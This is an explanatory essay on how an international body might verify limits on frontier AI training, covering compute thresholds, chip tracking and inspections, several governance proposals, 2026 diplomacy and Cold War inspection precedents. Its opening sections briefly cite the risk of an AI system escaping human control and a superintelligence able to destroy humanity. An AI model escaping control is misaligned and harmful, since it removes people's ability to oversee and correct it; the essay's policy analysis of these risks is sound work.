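# How a multinational body to verify frontier AI training could be organised

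## What states would verify, and why no joint body exists yet

A multinational body to verify frontier AI training would let states check that none of them trains AI models beyond a limit they have all accepted. No such body exists, and states have not yet made the agreement it would verify. Researchers have drafted treaties, including one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and have worked out in some detail what inspectors could measure. They have said much less about who would employ the inspectors, who would pay them, or who would decide that a member had cheated. Evidence on those questions has to come from nuclear and chemical inspectorates, military coalitions and economic theory, and applying it to AI always requires inference.

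Developers train an AI model by passing a huge body of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting the weights step by step until the network predicts the data well. A frontier training run produces a model at or near the highest capability of its time. It runs on AI chips, which are processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks in bulk, in data centres with large power supplies, cooling equipment and fast links between the machines. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reserve the term "large-scale" for work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months.

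Chips are a better target for control than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three relevant properties: large training runs need visible infrastructure, states can cut off the supply of advanced chips, and the number of operations roughly indicates what the resulting model can do. Some laws already rely on the last property by setting a FLOP threshold, a total number of arithmetic operations in a training run above which extra rules apply. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers report their own operation counts, and none of the European, American and British arrangements that Ansari compared includes an independent technical check on them.

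A domestic regulator can perhaps accept that, but rival states cannot, because a state that holds back alone weakens its own industry and still faces the danger from everyone else's systems. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, if handled carelessly, would escape human control or help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, trace the temptation to cheat to the same imbalance, in which the developer gains the capabilities while the risk falls on all of humanity.

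Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it. Here the good is a lower risk of catastrophe, and the free-rider is a state that keeps training while the others stop.

A credible commitment is a promise that others believe because the party making it would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Verification supports such a promise by making it likely that others will notice a breach, since the party loses nothing if nobody does.

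### From a threshold to chips and days

Inspectors cannot see operations. They can see chips, so they need a way to convert one into the other. If N chips each perform r operations a second at full speed, and a run achieves a share u of that speed in practice (its utilisation), then a total of C operations takes a time

t = C / (N × r × u).

An H100-class chip, for some years Nvidia's standard data-centre product, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example of utilisation in training. At that utilisation, 100,000 chips perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. They reach 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, while 10,000 chips need about 290 days.

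| Chips | Days to 10²⁵ operations | Days to 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 58 | 579 |
| 10,000 | 29 | 290 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 29 |

A verifier can use the number of chips at a site to decide how often to inspect it. With inspections every six months, a site with 10,000 chips could not finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations between visits, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish six.

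The table understates the risk from small sites. Methods for training one model across several data centres keep improving, and Scher and Thiergart consider a run over 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Even if spreading out the run took 30% more chip time, it would last 38 days instead of 29, a delay that a determined government could easily accept. The threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a little over 10²⁵ in two years, which is a month's work for 10,000 chips. An agreement with a fixed threshold would therefore need either regular revision or steadily wider coverage.

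### The chain of tasks

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two claims. A state must be able to prove both that its declared use of large-scale computing follows the rules and that it has no undeclared use. In practice, members declare their chips and what they do with them, inspectors count the chips, instruments monitor their use, analysts check samples of the declared work, somebody looks for undeclared sites, and the body reports its findings.

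The chain has an awkward property. A state that means to cheat will do so where it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of detection for the whole regime is roughly that of its weakest part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors would notice 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% of hidden ones. The regime's real figure is then close to 30%, and money spent on raising the 95 does almost nothing. (Baker and colleagues add that a state might also combine small violations in several places, which this rule of thumb ignores.)

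Declarations are made on paper, but some of the information in them is very sensitive. A list of sites reveals fairly little, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A record of use is more sensitive because it would cover model weights, training data and code, which a rival would most like to steal. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that a registry of chip owners and locations could be running in under a year.

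To count the chips, inspectors would visit each declared site and match the identifiers on a random sample against the registry. They would leave cameras and jointly monitored gates in place so that nobody could move chips undetected between visits. The gates have a precedent in START, the treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established, remote video inspection as relatively established, and audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. However, those ratings concern export enforcement, and a government has more ways to obstruct a visit than a chip buyer does.

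New chips are easier to track than the millions already in circulation, which were not tracked from the factory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the most advanced lithography machines. A body with observers at these few companies could follow every new chip into a declared data centre.

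Proposals for monitoring how chips are used go further than working equipment allows. Counting a site's chips establishes what the site could do, but the chips that train a model can also run it for customers (inference). Power draw and network traffic give some indication of which they are doing. Ansari reports that software classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative cloud settings, but nobody has tested them systematically against an operator who wants to fool them. Scher and Thiergart doubt that such readings alone would be reliable if a state controls the software on its own chips. In their example, utilisation is 40% in training and 20% in inference, and a difference that small is weak evidence for an accusation.

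They are more confident in a cruder method. The operator would wire the chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. That connection could carry text to and from users but would be too slow for the pods to train one model together efficiently. Inspectors could check the limit with slightly modified network equipment, cameras and physical visits, without seeing any code. The limit could also restrict permitted work, because image and video services may need more bandwidth than it allows.

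A second option is for inspectors to read the code of an approved workload once, record its pattern of power use, and then watch only for departures from that pattern. Even this brief access worries Scher and Thiergart, who suggest that inspectors might live on site, with restrictions on contact with their home country. That is a lot to ask of someone seconded by a government, and any body that used the method would face this difficulty, however its members organised it.

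Meters inside the chip could verify more than any of this, but none yet exists that a rival would trust. Existing H100s can count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering still requires research, and quotes an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it and another four years before enough chips have it. Devices that sit next to the chip and record its traffic look closer to ready, partly because operators could fit them to hardware they already own. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes one way to record everything that passes in and out of a cluster. An analyst must still compare that record with what the operator declared.

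Sample checks make that comparison. The operator declares a piece of work in enough detail for others to repeat part of it in a separate data centre, and if the results match, the declaration was true. Ideally, the second centre releases only a yes or a no. Finding a centre that both sides trust is difficult. Each side would have to believe that no supplier had planted a back door in the equipment, and Scher and Thiergart think that this could take years of joint work.

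An operator then uses these checks to add up the chip-hours it can prove did not go to a forbidden run, and shows that the remainder is too small for one. By the figures above, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, and a site of 100,000 chips has 876 million in a year. Inspectors must therefore account for about 92% of the site's chip-hours before they can rule out a single run. For a country with a million chips, the share rises above 99%, because a forbidden run takes the same number of chip-hours however many the country has. I/O records and re-running would have to become very good to account for that much, which is one argument for switching off, or physically restricting, any chips that nobody can check.

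### Looking for what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that the search for hidden sites would be the first part of the verification chain to fail as thresholds are lowered. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-class chips) but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a site with 5,000 such chips draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. A site of that size can pass for an ordinary industrial building.

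The research organisation Epoch AI has tried a similar search using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large, visible facilities, so a determined search could find at least that share. It also matched 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands to millions of chips still have no known owner, and 100,000 would be enough for the 29-day run.

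Scher and Thiergart therefore advise states to track chips from the factory onwards and to treat searching for secret buildings as a supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten partly agree. They argue that if every new chip enters a monitored site, the search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, though this would still be a large job for the first year or two. They also find that the eight proposals they compared pay more attention to watching declared facilities than to finding undeclared ones, which is the wrong priority if a verification system is only as reliable as its weakest part.

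People may do better here than instruments. Whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national technical means (a state's own intelligence sources, such as satellites) are available now. Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. Intelligence has a further drawback for a joint body because third parties have difficulty verifying it.

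The body's final reports will often be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, then moving to more intrusive checks, a temporary pause of the cluster in question, or partial penalties. Someone has to choose among these responses, and someone has to issue a finding, the formal judgement that a member has broken a rule. The survey by Baker and colleagues deliberately leaves open which organisation should do this, as do Koopmanschap and Barten, who assess only technical feasibility and set aside institutions, law and sovereignty.

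### How much of this works today

Declarations, visits, chip counts, cameras, interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new invention. Bandwidth limits and power signatures probably need a year or two of engineering. Secure on-chip meters and mutually trusted data centres need longer. Ansari points out that the mechanisms most desirable for a multilateral treaty are the least mature. He also warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing, on which most of these schemes depend, may not last long enough for them to be developed.

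Scher and Thiergart offer a way around the delay, because giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. If there is no technical way to verify what a chip did, an inspector can read the code on site. I find no reason in the technical literature to doubt this, but diplomats would then have to negotiate access in place of engineers building the technology. Scher and Thiergart also counted their lead times from late 2024, and Ansari's ratings of April 2026 suggest that work on the hardest items has barely begun. A body set up in the next few years would therefore rely mostly on human inspectors, whose presence would be intrusive and raise suspicions of spying.

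### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

Missing hardware does not explain why no joint body exists. Scher and Thiergart thought that states could verify many agreements even at short notice if governments worldwide showed as much political will as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Governments showed little such will in 2026, though Baker and colleagues point out that it can form quickly, as it did after those attacks and after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

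The United States opposed new institutions outright. In early September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 countries not to establish AI oversight bodies, according to a Reuters report cited in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but Stan notes that national regulators cite its language when they act at home. Washington maintained its opposition to a global body later that month at the UN Security Council, where the heads of AI laboratories spoke. It settled for a voluntary agreement with its own companies, the White House Accord. The bodies that governments did fund were national, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers.

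Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported would meet by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking what counts as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing models before release. That exchange could build some familiarity between the people who would one day have to inspect each other, but it gives neither government any evidence about the other's training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

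Trump confirmed the general US position in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said that the technology needed watching. Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Inspectors could not verify this agreement, because it sets no threshold, names no site and does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

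Some people in the industry sounded more alarmed than their governments. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of vastly smarter systems, and he urged researchers to leave their "default path". A Democratic member of Congress responded by calling for an urgent pause in advanced development, and a rule like that would need a verifier.

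The G20 leaders were due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American hosts had cut the programme from 16 working groups to four tracks and included AI as a field for innovation. By 4 December, they had also left the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank off the guest list, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). Having excluded the leaders of two existing institutions, the hosts are very unlikely to sponsor a new one. Britain takes over the G20 in 2027 and has privately indicated that it will invite both leaders back.

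## Two ways to organise the body, and the AI proposals that use them

Suppose several governments have agreed on a limit, and one of them sees in a satellite picture that another member's warehouse has far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. In a burden-sharing structure, members keep command of their own teams and divide tasks and costs among themselves. The suspicious government would send and pay for its own team, keep the records and tell the others as much as it chose. Each member would then decide for itself whether the owner had exceeded the limit. In a unified command structure, one head directs all inspectors, equipment and reporting. That head would order the visit, send the body's own staff and pay from a common budget. The body would keep the records in its archive and give members a single finding.

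The two structures therefore differ in who orders an inspection, who employs the inspectors, who pays, who holds the data, and who makes the finding. Few bodies follow one structure on all five points. The treaties between Washington and Moscow on intermediate-range and strategic missiles came close to pure burden-sharing, because they left verification to the two parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites around the world, is much nearer to unified command. Yet *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agency has benefited from satellite images and documents that member states supplied, for instance on Iran.

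The proposals for AI are mixtures too. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote a full draft agreement (November 2025) under which the United States and China would govern together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would slowly acquire its own inspectors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a body that certifies states and leaves them to regulate the firms. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes "Intelsat for AGI", a model based on the international satellite organisation of the 1960s, in which votes depend on investment. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do practically all economically useful human work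 more cheaply than people.

| | Draft agreement | International AI Agency | Certification of states | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders an inspection? | Shared: the US and China must both agree to inspect a suspected site | Unified, in the last phase | Shared: each state inspects its own firms | Unified: the project oversees large runs |
| Who employs the inspectors? | Both: US and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical staff | Unified, in the last phase | Shared | Open |
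| Who pays? | Unified budget, paid by the US and China | Open | Shared | Unified budget, paid by investors |
| Who holds the data? | Unified, with full copies for the US and China | Shared at first, among national institutes | Shared | Open |
| Who makes the finding? | Shared: the US and China, by consensus | Unified, but members control the penalty | Unified: the body grants or refuses a certificate | Shared: a weighted vote |

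"Open" means the author gives no clear answer to the question. The shared entries for certification are inferences from how Trager and his co-authors divide the work between the body and its members.

### Two rivals who check each other

Scher and his co-authors want to prevent superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Those limits are very low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. They chose cautious limits because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving.

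Low limits create a lot of work for inspectors. By the previous section's arithmetic, a site with 100,000 H100-class chips would pass 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so a visit every six months would be useless. The draft therefore provides for continuous on-site verification. It covers every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need roughly two years to reach the banned scale, even on generous assumptions. Scher and his co-authors concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find.

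An Executive Council governs the arrangement. The United States and China are its only initial members, and it decides by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If delay would endanger security, the Director-General can change a threshold at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

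National inspectors hold much of the power on site. In every member state, inspectors representing the United States and China must both be present and approve a monitored run in writing before it can begin, and either can refuse. A French laboratory would therefore need permission from an American and a Chinese official to train a medium-sized model in France. Staff of the technical body can examine the training code and data under supervision. The two powers would also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

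Members send the technical body a register of their chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days, and report each monitored run before it starts. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments. Other members have no right to the same access, although the Council can invite some of them to its discussions and give them sensitive information there. The draft relies for funding on assessed contributions (payments due under an agreed scale), which only Council members owe.

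If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, which the Council must approve by consensus. The host then has 24 hours to grant access. Both the host and the accuser must approve the inspectors, and no member has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The Council also decides whether a member has violated the agreement. It can then order extra monitoring, require the member to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. No article requires an accused Council member to stand aside, so on a plain reading the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

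Scher and his co-authors do not expect either power to depend on that finding. Each would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services and its copy of the joint data. A member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may also take protective action itself, and the Council reviews the action for compliance. The arrangement is therefore burden-sharing with shared data between the United States and China, but to countries such as France or South Korea it looks much more like unified command with those two powers in charge.

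The proposal centralises only the functions that need it, such as keeping the limits up to date, so that each power gives up as little autonomy as possible. A small Council can also change the rules quickly. The proposal describes giving an international body intelligence services good enough to reassure governments as unprecedented, and as unnecessary because states will spy on dangerous projects anyway.

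The other members would have good grounds to complain. The Netherlands, for example, would open its data centres to both powers and restrict its exports of chip-making machines. It could not vote on amendments, which take effect as soon as the Council agrees on them, and it would have no right to see the evidence about American or Chinese training. If the two powers chose to overlook each other's violations, no other member could force an inspection. Scher and his co-authors answer that the Council can grow, and that members may own and use AI chips under supervision while non-members lose access to them. These are reasons to join, but they give the Dutch government no evidence that the two largest developers are keeping the rule, and each new Council seat would add another veto.

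Sensitive sites are a difficulty even between the two powers. The draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to them and relies more on automated methods. The commentary's examples are the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies, which is probably where a government that meant to cheat would do it. According to the commentary, the agreement would be harder to win support for without lighter inspection of these sites, but treating sites differently could make it look unfair.

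Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign such a treaty as a state. It is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities through a three-way arrangement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. A verification body can evidently get access to a site without making the government there a full member, which matters for any structure that begins with a few states.

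### Inspecting firms, or certifying the states that inspect them

A body could avoid most of this trouble by never entering a data centre. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager and his co-authors propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than firms or AI projects. It would judge whether a state's oversight met an international standard, and the state would regulate its own developers. To make certification worth having, the paper proposes that states ban imports of goods if any AI in the supply chain comes from an uncertified jurisdiction.

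Belfield compares this with the international organisations for civil aviation and shipping and with the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering. Under that model, a national regulator would order the inspections, employ the inspectors and keep the firms' secrets. The joint body would only make a finding about the regulator.

The case for such a body starts from the weakness of purely national rules. Trager, Kreps and Harack note in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that many jurisdictions are already writing their own rules, in response to worries from bias to human extinction, and argue that these rules need international coordination. Certification would add that coordination with little disruption to existing regulators. It would also ease the fear of espionage, since a developer would show its code to its own government's officials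 rather than a rival's.

But certification assumes that the regulator wants to catch the offender. That is usually reasonable in aviation, because a government gains nothing when its airlines are unsafe. A government may gain a great deal from a forbidden training run, however, and may even have ordered it. Its laws and its regulator's files could be in order while the run went ahead somewhere else. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a military data centre would fall outside it. Penalising the United States or China would be difficult too, because if either lost its certificate, other members would have to stop buying a wide range of goods from one of their largest suppliers. Certification therefore seems better suited to stopping careless firms than to giving rival states evidence about each other.

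Belfield's International AI Agency would look at the firms and their computing clusters directly, as the IAEA looks at nuclear plants. He regards the difference between the two designs as one of degree, and his own agency would begin close to the shared end. It would develop in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models. Belfield, writing in September 2024, expected this to happen during 2025.
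2. The institutes form a working network that shares data, tests models jointly and perhaps exchanges staff.
3. Governments use the series of international AI summits to turn common practice into agreed safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by checking whether companies have published what they promised and later by trying out cryptographic methods, which can show whether a chip is busy without revealing its work.
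5. Inspectors make trial visits to the largest data centres and examine random chips or racks for signs that somebody has tampered with the monitoring.

The agency needs its own inspectors only in the fifth phase. Until then, national institutes do most of the work and hold the results. Belfield does not say who would pay or how members would vote, although both questions would need answers well before the first visit.

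He defends the slow start with the history of the IAEA. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. By the time he wrote, 178 of the 193 UN members had joined the agency. He also expects firms to support common standards because they do not want to give the same information to a dozen governments in different forms. Like the IAEA, his agency would promote the technology as well as police it, which gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

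Critics had attacked the comparison with the IAEA before Belfield took it up. Some objected that governments do not agree on the danger, and he replies that model evaluations will supply the missing evidence. Another objection is that software is intangible, and he answers that the training run is tangible. The second answer is stronger, because evaluations can show what a model does without producing agreement about what to do next.

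Belfield would pair this agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's safeguards. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not protect itself for long by stockpiling them. The agency would collect the evidence, but governments would control the exports and could reconsider their refusal when a state came back into compliance.

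Belfield would like every state with frontier developers to belong to the agency, but he thinks one made up of American allies, without China, is more likely. He cites general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of spying. Such an agency would inspect governments that mostly trust one another already, but it would have no access to the one they worry about most. Belfield points out that the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which the existing controls did not. The value of that offer to China depends on how badly it needs imported chips. Belfield reported in 2024 that most assessments put Chinese self-sufficiency in such chips years or even decades away. A year later Scher and his co-authors described an emerging Chinese supply chain that already produced some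 notable AI chips.

The timetable also looks optimistic. The third phase requires governments to agree on common safeguards, which is unlikely for now because the US government opposes new AI bodies.

### A majority for the largest investor

Both designs leave open how a much stronger member would fit in. Intelsat faced this problem from the start, because the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a system alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States instead brought in the Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia under interim agreements in 1964. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar developed the comparison with AI.

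Votes in Intelsat depended on use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. The formula also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Guam. New members could together hold no more than 17%, and the founders gave up votes in proportion to make room for them. The American share had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. (Reducing 60.1% by 17% gives 49.9%, so the published figures do not fit together exactly.)

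Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than that majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously. The definitive agreements, in force from 1973, capped the American vote at 40% however much the country used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT, the American company that had run Intelsat, to the organisation itself.

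The proposal of January 2026 gives the United States 52% of both the equity and the votes. The other founders would share 15%. They are the remaining members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%, though companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and major ones would need two-thirds. The author defends the American majority as necessary for the United States to take part, since the likely alternative is that it dominates AI without any partners. He also warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

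This organisation would build AI, so its verification duties are a small part of the plan. Members could train a model above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval and under oversight to check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than the one for the ban in the draft agreement, so many fewer runs would need monitoring. But inspectors would have to judge what a model was learning to do, which they cannot determine by counting chips. Non-members that had verifiably stayed below the same limit would keep their good standing, and with it cheap access to the project's models and trade in AI products. Forethought's draft treaty does not specify who would do the verifying.

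The voting rule would cause problems in a verification body. Major decisions include enforcement and whether a non-member is in good standing. With 52%, the United States could not win such a vote alone, but it could block one. That is tolerable in a satellite company, because the largest user has good reason to want the system to work. In a verification body, however, the member with the most chips most needs inspecting, and allocating votes by investment or use would give that member the most power over its own case.

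The two bodies would also be funded differently. Intelsat's members received satellite service and a return on their capital, whereas members of a verification body would pay contributions that earn no return, because the body would produce only evidence.

Some of the plan's other safeguards may be more useful to a verifier than its votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and every founding government would hold a kill switch for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the founders would also divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Scher and his co-authors mention a similar arrangement, which they left out of their draft, in which American and Chinese officials could permanently shut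 down each other's clusters if one side left the agreement. A lead state (the member that contributes most) might accept a physical check of this kind more readily than holding only a minority of the votes, but the check would depend on secure hardware that nobody has yet built.

Intelsat also shows how a small group can start quickly on unequal terms. The interim agreements came only two years after the American law of August 1962, partly because everyone knew that a second negotiation would follow. A verification body could likewise give the lead state a large share at first and set a date for reducing it. The proposal for AGI sets that date at five years after AGI arrives or in 2045, whichever is sooner, but five years after AGI is rather late for a rule meant to govern the approach to it.

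Forethought acknowledges that AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes sharing harder. The United States also depends more on its allies this time, because it needs them for chips, so they could probably demand better terms than the Europeans got in 1964. A bigger problem for the comparison is that the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat and launched a small competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intelsat is therefore good evidence of how allies can share power with a much stronger partner, but it never had to make rivals check each other.

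### Many members and no inspectors

China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, as Arab 48 reported in *بقيادة صينية* (2026). The United States is not among them.

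The organisation's supporters argue for it on grounds of representation. President Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, telling the opening conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His point is a fair criticism of a two-member council, and of an agency whose members are all American allies.

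The founding agreement, as reported, gives the organisation no role in verification. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and global governance and to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. The reports mention no training threshold, chip declarations, inspectors or procedure for deciding that a member has broken a rule. A French proposal from before the 2025 Paris summit was more ambitious. According to Belfield, France's national AI commission recommended a world AI organisation that would define binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

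The new organisation could still be useful to a verifier. Any regime that tracks chips needs declarations from countries that host data centres without training frontier models, and a forum that already includes Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Pakistan might collect them. But it could not tell China anything about American training, and an agency of American allies could not tell the United States anything about Chinese training, so even if governments built both, neither of the two largest developers could check the other. Before the new organisation could verify anything itself, China would have to let inspectors from countries such as Brazil or Kazakhstan into its data centres.

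## Dividing inspections among national teams

Members that keep command of their own teams must decide who inspects what. They first agree how many inspections each member must accept, then divide up the right to conduct them. A timetable stops two teams from arriving at the same data centre in the same week. Each team reports to its own government, which passes the results to the other members. The pooled reports show which sites several teams visited and which sites none visited, so members can adjust the next round. Nobody has tried this on AI training, but European armies ran such a system on a large scale from 1992, and Argentina and Brazil still inspect each other's nuclear plants.

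### Quotas and NATO's timetable

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its *Protocol on Inspection* (1990), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, set inspection quotas as a percentage of each state's "objects of verification", which were mostly brigades, regiments, air bases and depots holding these weapons. Each state had to accept inspections of 20% of its objects in the first 120 days, 10% in each of the next three years while it disposed of surplus weapons, 20% in a second 120-day check, and 15% a year after that. A state with 200 objects would have received 40 inspections in the first four months and 20 a year for the next three years.

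The inspecting state commanded its own team, paid for its journey to the host's border and chose the sites. The team could spend up to 48 hours at a site, under escort, and the host could refuse access to points it called sensitive. No state had to accept more than half of its yearly quota of inspections from any one state. Each alliance decided how to divide the inspections among its members.

NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee for this purpose in May 1990, six months before the signing. According to FAS's history of the inspections, two representatives from each of the 16 allies usually met once a month, and they made every decision by consensus. The committee commanded no inspectors. NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* (2022) describes it as a forum where allies coordinate national plans and avoid unwanted duplication.

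The committee based each ally's share of inspections in the East on the share it had to receive in the West, so an ally that received a tenth could expect to conduct about a tenth. The United States, with 8% of the Western total, would have conducted about 20 of the 251 inspections that NATO planned for the first 120 days. American planners had hoped for at least 20% of them and perhaps half. They argued that counting sites understated the American contribution to the alliance, and that the United States had the money and experience to inspect often. European allies wanted to inspect too, and after a heated debate the committee gave the United States 45 inspections, or 18%. According to FAS, this was possible partly because small allies with few sites of their own (Iceland had none) did not want to pay for full teams. They gave up inspections to the United States on condition that their inspectors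 could join the American teams. Britain stayed close to the formula. According to Hansard (1992), the record of the British Parliament, the government expected to receive around 30 inspections and conduct about the same number.

A similar bargain could suit an AI body. Under the exposure rule, a country with few large data centres would conduct few inspections, but its officials could see the evidence firsthand by joining another member's team.

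Scheduling was a separate problem, because 251 inspections had to fit into 120 days, or about six every three days. The treaty usually allowed only two teams in a country at once and never more than one at a site. An American colonel, John Reppert, proposed a grid with the Eastern states and Soviet military districts on one axis and three-day blocks on the other. Allies signed up for a place and a block, and the committee's staff negotiated when two wanted the same slot. The staff had to negotiate a lot, because most allies wanted to inspect Russia, somewhat fewer wanted Ukraine, and there was much less interest in the other states. Under the grid, teams also went to the unpopular countries, though each ally still chose the specific site.

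IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, reports that the Western states divided their treaty obligations fairly easily, while the remaining Warsaw Pact members, and later the Soviet successor states, fought "lively battles" over theirs. NATO had decades of practice in this kind of bargaining. An AI body that included both the United States and China would have no shared history of such bargaining, so its members should expect disputes like those among the Eastern states.

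NATO's division of labour also left gaps. The treaty let a state inspect each other member of its own group up to five times a year, but the allies agreed not to inspect one another. They also agreed, according to FAS, that only Germany would inspect the Soviet forces still stationed in the former East Germany, so the other 15 allies had to rely on German reports about those forces.

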